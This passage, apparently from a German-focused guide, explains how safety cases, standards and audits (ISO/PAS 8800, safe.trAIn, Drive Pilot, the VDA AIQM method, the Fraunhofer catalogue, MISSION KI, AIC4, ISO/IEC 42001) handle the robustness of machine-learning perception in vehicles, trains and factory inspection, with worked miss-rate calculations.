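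A second identical camera and network would protect against a broken cable but hardly against these misses, because identical networks given almost the same image usually make the same mistake.

Engineers can avoid many errors in ordinary software through strict programming rules and find others by analysing the code. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the final report on a German rail project, explains that neither approach works in the same way for machine learning, where only targeted tests reveal the errors. A safety case for a neural network therefore depends more on tests, although no set of tests covers every scene.

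### Three documents for cars

Carmakers use three ISO documents that divide the problem by the cause of the danger:

| Document | Edition | What it covers | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | The camera loses power |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, and foreseeable misuse | The camera is too weak for a dim street |
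| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Errors of AI elements in the vehicle | The training images contain hardly any people with umbrellas |

ISO 26262 assigns each safety function a level from A to D according to how dangerous its failure would be, and sets numerical targets for random hardware failures at the stricter levels. These targets are useful for brakes and power supplies, but they don't limit how many pedestrians a neural network may fail to detect.

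ISO/PAS 8800 overlaps with the other two. It addresses "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements in series-production vehicles other than mopeds, according to ISO (2024). (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work into phases that each supply evidence for the safety argument: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. The British BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an object detection example.

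Zeller and Schnitzer point out that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify which safety requirements the AI has to fulfil. A carmaker that follows all of the document's phases therefore still has to justify its own miss rate. The document is likely to change, because ISO moved it to the "to be revised" stage in February 2026.

### Trains, robots and everything else

VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a rule from the German electrical engineering association VDE, covers autonomous systems in any industry. Its six parts deal with terminology, management, the whole solution, the system, the individual technology and the time after release. Röhrig lists editions from June 2021 (Parts 2, 3 and 6), July 2021 (Part 1), December 2022 (Part 5) and October 2023 (Part 4). For a robot maker, the rule's main addition is Part 6, because conditions can change after release.

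ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers AI in safety functions generally. It sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety methods are enough for them. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this guidance into requirements, but in July 2026 Portail Qualité still listed it as under development.

Railway software has the strictest rule. EN 50716, the European standard for such software, marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at all four safety integrity levels, which grade how dependable a safety function must be. It allows them only for software below those levels. Röhrig explains that a firm can depart from the standard if it justifies the departure, for example with measures from TR 5469 or the VDE rule. The firm then has to prove that the measures work for its own product, because no ready-made set of measures exists for any level.

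For factory machines, Fraunhofer IPA, a research institute for manufacturing, proposes five criteria. People must be able to explain every decision. Engineers should verify the algorithm formally before use, add statistical tests where the system is too large for formal methods, quantify its uncertainty and monitor it in operation. The other four criteria are compatible with the methods for the parts camera, but explainability is much harder to achieve. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, a report on the same rail project by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, calls complete end-to-end explainability unrealistic. Röhrig adds that the conclusions drawn from heat maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a result, depend strongly on who interprets them.

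The maker of the machine guard could avoid most of this dispute. A conventional laser scanner can stop the robot arm whenever anything enters the danger zone, and the neural network can slow the arm down earlier when a person approaches. The safety argument then rests on the scanner, and a mistake by the network costs production time. This works only where a simple measurement is sufficient to detect danger, which is true of a fenced robot cell but not of a street. (Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker would still have to show that the network can't override the scanner.)

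### Eight premises for a pedestrian at dusk

Suppose the shuttle has a camera with a neural network, and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, with separate detection software. It brakes if either detects a pedestrian ahead. Its safety case for dusk could rest on these premises:

1. **Operating conditions.** The shuttle drives only on its approved route, at up to 30 km/h and with at least 5 lux of light on the road. A speed limiter and a light sensor enforce this.
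2. **Distance.** Detection at 15 metres is early enough. The shuttle travels 4.2 metres in the half second before the brakes act and 8.7 metres while braking at 4 m/s², or 12.9 metres in total.
3. **Camera.** The camera misses at most 1% of pedestrians. The evidence is a test with 299 independent encounters and no miss.
4. **Representative tests.** The pedestrians, streets and light in the tests resemble those on the route.
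5. **Lidar.** The lidar misses at most 2%, based on 149 encounters without a miss.
6. **Independence.** A miss by the camera doesn't make a miss by the lidar more likely.
7. **Braking.** When either sensor detects a pedestrian, the shuttle brakes. Engineers show this with the methods of ISO 26262.
8. **Acceptance.** The risk that remains is low enough.

If the first seven premises hold, both sensors miss a pedestrian in at most 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of encounters. A shuttle with 20 encounters a year would then have at most 0.004 misses a year, and a fleet of 50 would have at most 0.2, or one every five years.

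No calculation can establish the eighth premise. If human drivers failed to stop in one of 1,000 such encounters, the same fleet with drivers would have one failure a year, five times as often as the driverless fleet. An authority might accept that comparison, or it might expect more from a machine.

The calculation also leaves out pedestrians who become visible too late for the shuttle to stop. If someone steps out from behind a parked van eight metres ahead, the shuttle hits them at about 22 km/h even if it detects them immediately. The maker has to treat this risk separately, for example by lowering the speed next to parked vehicles.

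### Dark coats and fog

The fourth premise is hard to support because nobody has a complete list of the factors that affect performance. Suppose the camera misses 20% of people in dark coats in front of a dark hedge and 0.5% of everyone else. If such people make up 2% of the pedestrians in the test, the camera's overall miss rate is 0.89%, which is within the limit. If they make up 10% of pedestrians on the route in November, the miss rate there is 2.45%.

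The maker can record the route at dusk for some weeks and compare clothing, light and background with the test data. It can also use shadow mode, in which the system runs during normal journeys without controlling the vehicle. Each time the human driver brakes for a pedestrian the system didn't detect, the maker discovers a failure it hadn't anticipated. Shadow mode probably provides the best available evidence for this premise, but it takes a long time and can't reveal pedestrians whom both the driver and the system overlooked.

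Assuming that the two sensors miss independently is even more tempting, because it greatly reduces the testing required. Testing them separately takes 448 encounters, while showing directly that they jointly miss at most 0.02% of encounters would take about 15,000 encounters without a joint miss.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) shows how much a safety argument can depend on redundant channels failing independently. It proposes a design for driverless freight trains in which this independence lowers the probability of a detection failure. Different sensors often fail for different reasons. For example, low sun can blind a camera but hardly affects a lidar.

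Fog affects both. Suppose 5% of the shuttle's encounters happen in fog, where the camera misses 15% of pedestrians and the lidar 30%. In clear air, they miss about 0.26% and 0.53%. The overall rates are still 1% and 2%, so both sensors meet their requirements. But even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, the joint miss rate is

0.05 × 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.0026 × 0.0053 ≈ 0.23%

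This is 11 times the original estimate. The fleet would have more than two misses a year instead of one every five years, and almost all of them would occur in fog.

If the shuttle stays in the depot when it is foggy, the joint rate falls to 0.0014%, far below the original estimate. The argument then also depends on the shuttle being able to recognise fog. A fog sensor that missed one foggy encounter in ten would raise the rate to 0.025%. Even so, the maker has replaced a very difficult requirement, detecting pedestrians in fog, with an easier one, detecting fog.

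### KI Absicherung

The German car industry tried to develop a safety argument for pedestrian detection in a project called KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"). From 2019 to 2022, Volkswagen led a group of carmakers, suppliers, software firms and research institutes. They worked largely with computer-generated street scenes, which provide the exact position of every pedestrian. They looked for typical weaknesses of neural networks, developed ways to measure and reduce them, and tried to connect the measurements to a safety case.

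Such scenes, like rendered images of factory parts, are weak evidence for the fourth premise until someone shows that a network responds to them as it does to real ones. Zeller and Schnitzer, who cite KI Absicherung as related work, write that methods exist for measuring the gap between synthetic and real data, but they know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates that the gap is absent.

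*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) examines one small part of a safety argument in detail. A detector usually marks each pedestrian with a rectangle. If the rectangle leaves out an arm or a leg, the car may pass too close even though it detected the person. Cheng, Schuster and Burton added a processing step that errs on the side of caution when it marks a pedestrian's position. They first wrote an assurance case for this step in partly formal language, then translated it into mathematical statements and tried to prove them with software.

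The attempt exposed claims that the written case had left out. It also revealed limits in Dempster–Shafer theory, which engineers use to combine their degrees of confidence in different parts of an argument. Three specialists overlooked necessary claims in an argument about rectangles, so a case for a whole vehicle probably has many more gaps. A proof of this kind still can't show that the premises are true, because it covers only the logic.

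### safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project tried to build a safety case for a driverless regional train. Siemens led it from January 2022 to March 2025. The other participants included Siemens Mobility, Fraunhofer, two universities, several software firms, DIN and VDE, and the rail or systems businesses of TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD. The budget was €23 million, according to RAILTARGET's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project*.

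The train had to detect people on the track and objects large enough to endanger its passengers, such as fallen trees or cars. The required detection range was 600 metres. A train at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.8 m/s² after a delay of two seconds needs almost 540 metres to stop. If it detects a car on the track only 300 metres ahead, it hits the car at about 70 km/h.

The partners trained their networks on OSDaR23, a public collection of railway sensor data, and on earlier Siemens recordings. For the tests, Siemens Mobility drove a vehicle with sensors towards dummies of people and cars on a railway site in Berlin-Spandau. Another partner, BIT Technology Solutions, generated artificial scenes. Late test data contributed to a three-month extension of the project.

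*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) explains that one network in the resulting system marks every pixel that belongs to the track. Other networks detect people and large objects, and further software combines their results with lidar measurements. The designers had to weigh braking on a single detection against requiring several sensors to agree. Under the first rule, the train misses fewer obstacles but makes more unnecessary stops.

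#### As good as a driver

The overall target was to be "as good as driver". Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, translates this into a 1% probability of failure on demand, meaning that the system may miss one obstacle in 100. The team chose a rate per obstacle rather than per hour because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. The team would measure this rate on a set of scenarios, so the result depends on how many of them are difficult. The target would be easy to reach if most scenarios showed people in bright clothing on straight track.

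The comparison with a driver has a legal basis in EU rules on railway safety, which allow a simplified approval if a new system has similar functions and interfaces to an existing one. However, few people had published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) adds 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distance from the obstacle, taken in controlled experiments with different speeds, obstacle sizes, colour contrasts and train protection systems. These give developers specific figures to match. But drivers in an experiment may be more alert than those at the end of a night shift, so the data could set a higher standard than everyday driving.

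#### 22 concerns

The safety case drew on a list of 22 concerns about AI, including wrong labels, unsuitable data splits, poor robustness and drift. For each concern, the team worked out what it meant for the train, turned that into a requirement that engineers could check, and looked for evidence. To address wrong labels, for example, people and software checked the image labels.

Zeller and Schnitzer report that existing methods can deal with many of the concerns, and that the team couldn't demonstrate a solution for several others:

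- It couldn't show that artificial scenes were close enough to real ones.
- It lacked a reliable way to find the rare, difficult cases within the operating conditions and show that the network handled them.
- It didn't address whether uncertainty remained acceptably low and whether the train could monitor it reliably.

These are some of the main weaknesses in the shuttle's argument too, so the shuttle's maker can't simply borrow a solution from the railways.

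The case as a whole rested on five "pillars": suitable processes, different kinds of redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, tests, and monitoring in operation. Zeller states that the pillars can compensate for one another's weaknesses. They can do so only if those weaknesses lie in different places, so the argument again depends on a premise of independence, this time among the pillars. For example, if no one has thought of a child in a grey coat on grey ballast, the test may not include one, the experts may not ask about one, and the monitor may treat one as background.

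#### What the TÜV companies concluded

The assessors criticised the system even though they were project partners. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the system didn't meet its functional requirements, particularly the 600-metre range. Röhrig and Walter (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, conclude that its detection performance in tests rules out the intended use. Neither report gives a miss rate to compare with the 1% target.

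Röhrig also found the reasons for the chosen thresholds unconvincing and doubted whether the tests were representative or large enough. It was unclear whether combining the components improved the system. Nobody had examined the software tools used for training, although an error in them can end up in the product and is hard to find.

Meller and colleagues write that the safety architecture integrates different sensors and both AI and conventional detection. According to Röhrig, the project considered this kind of redundancy but didn't implement it. Both accounts can be true if the first describes the design and the second describes what the partners built and demonstrated. A safety case can rely only on the latter, so the claim that another channel would catch a network's mistake remained unproved.

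Röhrig considers the general method promising if engineers apply it more thoroughly. One useful result is an extra section in the technical safety report, nicknamed "Section 2½". It records dangerous errors that engineers found in testing but couldn't correct, often because retraining would have caused side effects elsewhere. Conventional safety reports have no obvious place for known faults that will stay in the product. Listing them would also help an operator decide where the train shouldn't run.

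More recent work has begun with easier tasks. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) describes driverless shunting and stabling, in which a train moves between sidings and prepares itself for service. Trains usually move slowly in sidings, so they need far less than 600 metres to stop. After the project's practical tests, the head of Siemens Mobility's infrastructure business told Global Railway Review that fully automated driving in open rail systems is "feasible". The project has laid groundwork for approval, but a successful trial doesn't establish a miss rate.

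### Drive Pilot's narrow limits

Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for a self-driving car by restricting when the car may drive itself. Its Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but has to take over when the car signals. In December 2021 the KBA, Germany's federal motor transport authority, approved it under UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping.

The KBA approves a type of vehicle or system, not individual cars. Under the regulation, the manufacturer has to document the system and its safety concept, and testers check it on a track and in traffic. In certain situations, such as another car cutting in, the system has to avoid every collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. It also has to give the driver time to take over and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

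The original version worked only up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited it to motorway traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz told Carscoops that the limit was later raised to 95 km/h in Germany but stayed at 60 km/h in the United States. The news aggregator Particle.news lists further conditions: mapped motorways, daylight, clear weather, readable lane markings and often a vehicle in front.

Each of these limits removes a premise that would be hard to prove. A motorway has hardly any pedestrians, so the safety case needs much less evidence about pedestrians in dark coats. Excluding rain and darkness removes two of the conditions most likely to impair the camera and the lidar together. A vehicle in front shows that the lane is passable as far as that vehicle. The network doesn't have to be robust to heavy rain if the car reliably detects rain and hands over to the driver in time. The remaining weak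 point is the driver, who may be watching a film and has to understand the traffic within seconds.

Mercedes-Benz confirmed that the revised S-Class of January 2026 would no longer include Drive Pilot, according to EVMagz, which expected the same for the electric EQS. A spokesperson quoted by Particle.news cited limited customer benefit and high development costs. WardsAuto reports that the company is working on a later Level 3 system for speeds of up to 130 km/h and testing a driverless prototype taxi in Abu Dhabi.

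### Driverless in Nuremberg

The Nuremberg underground has carried passengers without drivers since 2008. Zeller's presentation places it among systems with narrow operating conditions. The trains run on their own track, mostly in tunnels, where they meet no cars and hardly any trees, and a control system tracks the position of every train. For approval, the operator had to show that the train control was safe, that doors wouldn't trap passengers, and that sensors in the stations would stop a train if someone fell onto the track. Because the operating conditions are narrow, it didn't have to prove that a camera could recognise any obstacle in an open landscape.

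The evidence from Nuremberg covers a short list of known dangers, and most of it comes from conventional safety engineering. A regional train on an open line would need the evidence that safe.trAIn failed to produce. Nuremberg's long record of service is therefore weak evidence about whether such a train would be safe.

German road law also relies on restricted areas. Since 2021 it has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads if the KBA grants the vehicle an operating permit and the responsible state authority approves the area where it will run. The manufacturer must provide a risk assessment, a safety concept and evidence of protection against cyberattacks. A person outside the vehicle must be able to switch the driving system off, and the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself. For the shuttle, the approved area would make the fourth premise much easier to support, because the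 manufacturer could record every street on the route.

### The price of narrow limits

A maker can demonstrate safety for a few conditions much sooner than for all of them, but narrow limits give customers less use for their money. Particle.news reports an American price of about $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot. A customer who spends 200 hours a year on motorways and can use the system for a tenth of that time would pay about $125 per hour of use.

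Mercedes-Benz has now turned to a system with much wider limits but less automation. On 20 November 2026 it announced that the KBA had approved MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which assists along the whole navigation route, including junctions, traffic lights and dense city traffic. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible, according to Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*. The KBA approved it after extensive tests under another UN regulation, R171 (Hesse, 2026, *Mercedes darf assistiert durch deutsche Städte fahren*). Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich can try it from December, and it is due to launch generally in Germany in the first half of 2027.

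The new system can work in a busy city because its safety case includes an attentive human. That assumption needs as much scrutiny as the assumption that two sensors are independent. A driver who has watched the car handle 500 junctions correctly may well pay less attention at the next one, and the junctions that the system handles badly, because of low sun or an unusual road layout, can be difficult for people too. A broad Level 2 approval is therefore not evidence that the software alone is more robust than Drive Pilot was.

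A maker could instead widen the limits of a Level 3 system in steps, as Mercedes-Benz did when it went from 60 to 95 km/h. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so that step made it two and a half times as long. At 130 km/h it would be almost five times as long as at 60, and the maker would need new evidence that the sensors work over the additional distance.

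## Company approval, outside audits and quality labels

Mercedes-Benz had to convince the KBA that Drive Pilot was safe before customers could use it. No authority examines the parts camera before it starts sorting, so somebody at the plant has to decide whether the test results are good enough. The plant can follow a published procedure to decide, and it can pay an outsider to check the evidence. It may be tempted to skip both steps if the camera's maker has a certificate.

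### The VDA's two-step approval method

The VDA's 2026 guide has a chapter on approving AI systems in quality management. The guide excludes AI functions in vehicles, so a carmaker can use the approval method for a camera that inspects brackets but not for one that detects pedestrians from a moving car.

In the first step, the firm asks how badly a malfunction would affect the company. It rates the project as AIQM-1 (low risk), AIQM-2 (moderate) or AIQM-3 (high) in each of seven groups:

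| Risk group | What leads to AIQM-3 |
|---|---|
| AI regulation | The system is high-risk under the AI Act |
| Data protection | It uses sensitive data, or data whose use could violate other people's rights |
| Bias and fairness | Bias is very likely |
| Transparency | Nobody can trace most of the important decisions |
| Financial risk | Wrong outputs cause considerable costs |
| Reputation | An incident could become a public scandal |
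| Product characteristics | The product has an ISO 26262 level of C or D, a "special characteristic" or cybersecurity requirements |

A special characteristic is a feature that needs extra control because it can affect safety or legal compliance, for example. The highest rating in any group applies to the whole project. This is better than an average, which would let a firm offset a serious safety risk with excellent data protection.

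In the second step, the firm checks the system against up to 37 requirements, which the VDA sorts into 11 phases. The class determines how many of them apply:

| Phase | AIQM-1 | AIQM-2 | AIQM-3 | Examples that matter for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application area | 4 | 5 | 5 | Purpose and, if necessary, robustness requirements |
| Understanding of data | 1 | 1 | 1 | Variations that the data must include |
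| Data collection | 1 | 3 | 4 | Data that suit the task |
| Data preparation | 1 | 2 | 4 | Bias analysis (AIQM-3 only) |
| Modelling | 1 | 2 | 3 | Calibration (from AIQM-2) |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 5 | Robustness and edge-case tests (from AIQM-2) |
| Preparation for use | 2 | 3 | 3 | Contingency plan |
| Integration | 0 | 0 | 2 | Records of software and data versions |
| Performance verification | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stress tests (from AIQM-2) |
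| Go-live | 1 | 1 | 1 | Customer knows the system's limits |
| Continuous improvement | 0 | 4 | 5 | Data monitoring (from AIQM-2) |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 37 | |

In AIQM-1, the firm has to show that the system fulfils its purpose but doesn't have to test it under difficult conditions. From AIQM-2 upwards, the VDA recommends stress tests with extreme conditions, borderline cases and inputs designed to confuse the model. It also advises firms with low-risk projects to consider the requirements for higher classes.

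Whether anyone tests robustness therefore depends largely on the rating. Moving a project from AIQM-2 to AIQM-1 removes 14 requirements, and the people who rate the project may be the ones who would have to meet them. A plant would be wise to have someone outside the project check the rating.

For each requirement, the firm records whether the system meets it and why, or why the requirement doesn't apply. An unmet requirement doesn't automatically block approval. The VDA expects the firm to assess the remaining risk and then accept or reduce it. For example, if the plant hasn't tested its camera with a smeared lens, it could still approve the camera on condition that somebody wipes the lens every morning.

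The company has to decide for itself who takes part in the approval and who signs it. The VDA also sets no minimum detection rate, so two plants could follow the method correctly and reach opposite decisions about the same camera. The method's main benefit is a written justification that someone can check if the camera later misses a defect.

### Approving a camera that identifies struts

In the VDA's example of optical inspection, a system recognises which variant of a structural strut a product contains. It takes a picture, prepares the image, locates the strut and identifies the variant so that the part can be sorted. A person uses the result for further quality checks.

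The guide doesn't assign this system a risk class, but the seven groups suggest one. Pictures of struts contain no personal data, and an internal inspection system is unlikely to cause a scandal or count as high-risk under the AI Act. However, if the system uses a neural network, engineers can usually trace its decisions only in part, which puts it in AIQM-2 for transparency. The firm would then have to test robustness even if every other group were low. If the customer has made the choice of strut a special characteristic, perhaps because the wrong variant would weaken the car in a crash, the project moves up to AIQM-3, which adds 11 requirements, including monitoring of the model itself.

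The guide lists several ways for the recognition to go wrong, with a check for each:

- The system may classify a different component. A fixed rule can compare the position of the supposed strut with a reference point, such as a screw.
- The camera may have moved. Software can check whether screws, edges and drill holes appear where they should.
- Shadow, dirt or another part may obscure the strut. Software can compare its size, shape and colour with reference values. The system can also classify the head, middle and connection of the strut separately and see whether the answers agree.

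If a check fails, the plant should treat the result as uncertain and inspect the part by hand. The position rule is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on the network, so the rule and the network are less likely to fail together. Checking three areas of the strut offers less protection because the same network classifies all three, and one shadow can cover the whole strut.

The VDA recommends proving the inspection's suitability with a method for tests that produce a category, such as "variant A", instead of a measurement. It rejects the confidence score as a quantitative criterion because the score isn't a measured value. A supplier therefore can't use a rise in average confidence from 91% to 96% as proof that its camera has improved.

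The rules for later changes are less convincing. In this example, the VDA counts changes to the model or its weights (the numbers set during training) as minor. The firm has to document them, but it needs a new proof of suitability only if they affect the inspection result, which it can't know without running a test. The earlier retraining for a new surface finish, which made the camera worse on the old one, would at first count as minor under these rules.

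### The Fraunhofer catalogue, from risk analysis to verdict

An outside assessor needs a procedure that also works beyond the car industry. The Fraunhofer institute IAIS published one as a catalogue in German in 2021, and *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) presents it in English. Developers can use the catalogue to document a system, and assessors to examine one.

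The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessment starts with the damage that a failure in each dimension could cause. If the need for protection is low, the assessor can leave the dimension out, as with fairness for a camera that sees only brackets. The assessment always includes reliability. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if wrong outputs did no harm, the firm could just as well use a system that produces random outputs.

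Robustness is one of five risk areas within reliability:

- **Standard cases:** the system makes mistakes on ordinary inputs.
- **Robustness:** inputs are noisy, distorted or manipulated, but the system should still process them correctly.
- **Intercepting errors:** inputs lie outside the system's task, and it should detect them instead of processing them.
- **Uncertainty estimation:** the uncertainty figures are missing, unrealistic or unusable.
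- **Control of dynamics:** performance declines because the model or its surroundings change.

The catalogue's "application boundary" separates robustness from interception. If the parts camera has to cope with brackets rotated by up to 15 degrees, judging a bracket at 12 degrees correctly is a matter of robustness. A bracket at 40 degrees is a matter of interception, and the system should send it to an inspector. The system should also react to a person on the conveyor belt, Poretschkin and colleagues' own example of an unexpected input in a closed setting.

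For rotated brackets, the assessment would go through these steps:

1. **Risk analysis and objectives.** The maker estimates how often brackets arrive at an angle, how large the angle is and what a missed defect would cost. It then sets the boundary at 15 degrees and states which remaining risk is acceptable.
2. **Criteria.** The maker chooses a metric and a target, such as a detection rate of at least 94% between 10 and 15 degrees, and justifies both. It also states how well the test data must cover this range.
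3. **Measures.** The maker reduces the risk or shows by testing that it is under control. Measures can concern the data, the AI component, its embedding in the larger system or its operation. Of the eight robustness measures in the catalogue, four call for test reports, and the others need only documentation.
4. **Overall assessment.** The maker or assessor compares the results with the criteria and records every target that the system missed.
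5. **Summary.** The remaining risks in all five areas count together as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. A final judgement weighs the six dimensions against one another, since a measure that helps one may harm another.

As in a safety case, the evidence has to support a stated claim. The catalogue also helps an assessor judge the tests. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that if the training and test images contain only rotations of 90 degrees, a good result doesn't show that the model can handle rotations of 45 degrees. In another example, a model distinguished ships from other objects mainly by the pattern of the waves. The developers discovered this with a heat map and retrained the model on images with more varied waves.

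Like DIN SPEC 92001-2, the catalogue leaves the numerical limits to the user. Poretschkin and colleagues chose this approach because a limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Two assessors could therefore disagree on whether a result of 94% is enough.

Assessments can also vary in depth. An assessor may evaluate only the developer's documents or may run independent tests, which give more assurance. A system can also receive a positive result before it goes into operation, when the assessor can only judge whether the planned response to drift would be sufficient, not observe whether it works. Two reports that cite the catalogue can therefore be based on very different evidence, and a buyer should find out who ran the tests.

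### What trial audits found

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes a trial of the catalogue by researchers from Graz, Austria. They tried to certify EmoPy, open-source software that recognises emotions in faces, as used in a project called RIOT. They could inspect all the code, and former developers answered questions, but the system no longer had a team maintaining it.

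The assessment of EmoPy didn't produce a positive result, and robustness tests were among the missing evidence. Autischer and colleagues found that the catalogue gave the assessment a useful structure but was cumbersome and time-consuming. EmoPy is an abandoned project, not a German industrial product, so the case provides little evidence of how often companies would pass. It does show that an assessor can identify a lack of robustness evidence without measuring robustness. The assessment didn't establish whether EmoPy would have passed a robustness test.

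TÜV Austria, which is not one of the German TÜV companies, has audited several AI systems in production. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes its audit catalogue, which sets stricter requirements for evidence. The maker has to define the area of use statistically, the required performance depends on the risk, and the system has to pass a statistical test on independently sampled data. For the parts camera, that could mean collecting new brackets from the line instead of reusing the maker's photographs.

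In these audits, Schweighofer and colleagues repeatedly found leaks between training and test data, poorly defined areas of use, neglected biases and missing controls for drift. The first two can spoil a robustness test before it starts. If the test photographs were in the training data, the measured detection rate is too high in any light, and if the area of use is undefined, testers don't know which lighting conditions to test. An audit that only confirmed that a test report existed could miss both problems. The white paper comes from the auditor and its partners, who have an interest in showing that audits are useful, but the problems it describes are well known in machine learning.

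### MISSION KI, AIC4 and ISO/IEC 42001

Smaller firms that want something quicker than a full assessment can use MISSION KI's voluntary quality standard for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. MISSION KI, a federal initiative, published the standard in November 2025. PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, Fraunhofer IAIS and VDE developed it, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025).

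According to the OECD's catalogue entry on the *MISSION KI* standard, firms normally assess their own AI systems. They describe the system, determine how much protection it needs and grade it from A to D on detailed points. If the need for protection is high for a criterion such as robustness, the combined grade must be an A. Reliability is always assessed. The procedure encourages technical tests, but outside validation is optional. A pass means only that the documented measures appear appropriate, and the standard doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

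A pass applies to one version of the system and lapses if the purpose or implementation changes significantly, or if conditions shift, for example through drift. This rule is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the drift. In the earlier case of the tighter limit for hairline scratches, the change was not visible in the images, so the firm could have kept showing customers an invalid pass for weeks without knowing it.

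AIC4 is a BSI catalogue for buyers of AI cloud services. It supplements C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. An auditor examines the provider's processes and controls and writes a report for customers. The provider must analyse what a lack of robustness could cause and take precautions. It must also tell customers the type, extent and limits of the service's robustness.

According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), an audit report doesn't by itself mean that a service is robust enough for a given use. The BSI calls it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness. It doesn't select the auditors or review their work, and there is no AIC4 certificate. The BSI has decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test methods continues. More recently, it has published a catalogue for AI in finance, which is presented in d-fine's *Test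 Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, concerns the organisation. It requires a firm to set up a management system for AI, with a policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections when something goes wrong. A certification body examines the management system and usually issues a certificate for three years, with shorter audits in between. (EN 18286, the standard for quality management under the AI Act, is a separate document.)

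| | What is examined | Who examines it | How robustness enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDA method | One AI system and its development | The company that uses it | Tests from AIQM-2, with the company's own limits |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | One AI application | Developer or outside assessor | Tests, which the assessor may repeat or only read about |
| TÜV Austria catalogue | One AI system and its development | TÜV Austria | Minimum performance, with a statistical test on independent data |
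| MISSION KI | One version of a low-risk system | The provider, or an outsider if it wishes | Grades based on documents and tests |
| AIC4 | A cloud service and the processes behind it | An auditor | The provider's analysis, precautions and stated limits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | A certification body | Procedures for managing risk, with no robustness score for a product |

Little public information exists on how many firms use these schemes. Nobody has to report AIC4 audits to the BSI, so the BSI can't count them. The OECD entry on MISSION KI lists no use cases. According to *TrustifAI*, the German research centre DFKI has tried out test methods for the standard in five medical and health applications. These trials were part of a publicly funded project, so they don't show that companies have adopted the standard.

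### What testing companies sell

VDE sells help with the MISSION KI standard. According to VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the service begins with a workshop, then VDE and the client take turns working through the assessment and document the result together. This can be very useful to a firm that has never written a robustness requirement. However, a customer shouldn't treat the resulting report as an independent examination, because VDE helped to produce it.

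Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* include testing a client's system and writing a scientific evaluation report. The auditing firm KPMG offers AIC4 audits to cloud providers that have a valid C5 attestation.

Besides the TÜV companies' joint certification programme, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland offer certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Customers should check whether a given certificate covers the product or the organisation, since they may know TÜV from car inspections and assume that any AI certificate means the product itself was examined.

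IABG, the company that initiated the German specification on uncertainty estimates, does testing and engineering work under contract, so the client decides what the testers examine. Testers hired only to review documents won't measure the detection rate in dim light, and that measurement alone wouldn't show whether the manufacturer can handle the next change.

### From a certificate to a robust product

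Suppose the maker of the parts camera is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and has 40 AI models on the market. The auditor looks closely at the records of five. If the auditor picks the five at random, there is an 87.5% chance that the model in the plant's camera is not among them.

A maker's certificate can be justified even if its camera isn't robust to a new surface finish. Suppose the auditor finds a test plan, a justified limit and a signed report showing that the camera found 98% of defects on the two finishes known at the time. The plant then changes its metal supplier, and detection falls to 85%. When the plant complains, the maker's staff record the complaint, find the cause and retrain the model. The certificate remains justified because they followed their procedures.

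The certificate is still evidence of a kind, because well-organised firms may also build better cameras. Suppose that 60% of camera makers sell a product that would withstand a change of metal. Of these makers, 90% have a management certificate, and so do 70% of the others. The probability that a certified maker's camera would withstand the change is then

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 66%

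The certificate raised the buyer's estimate of the probability that the camera is robust by only six percentage points. If 95% of robust cameras and 10% of the others pass a test on several unfamiliar metals, a pass would raise that estimate from 60% to 93%.

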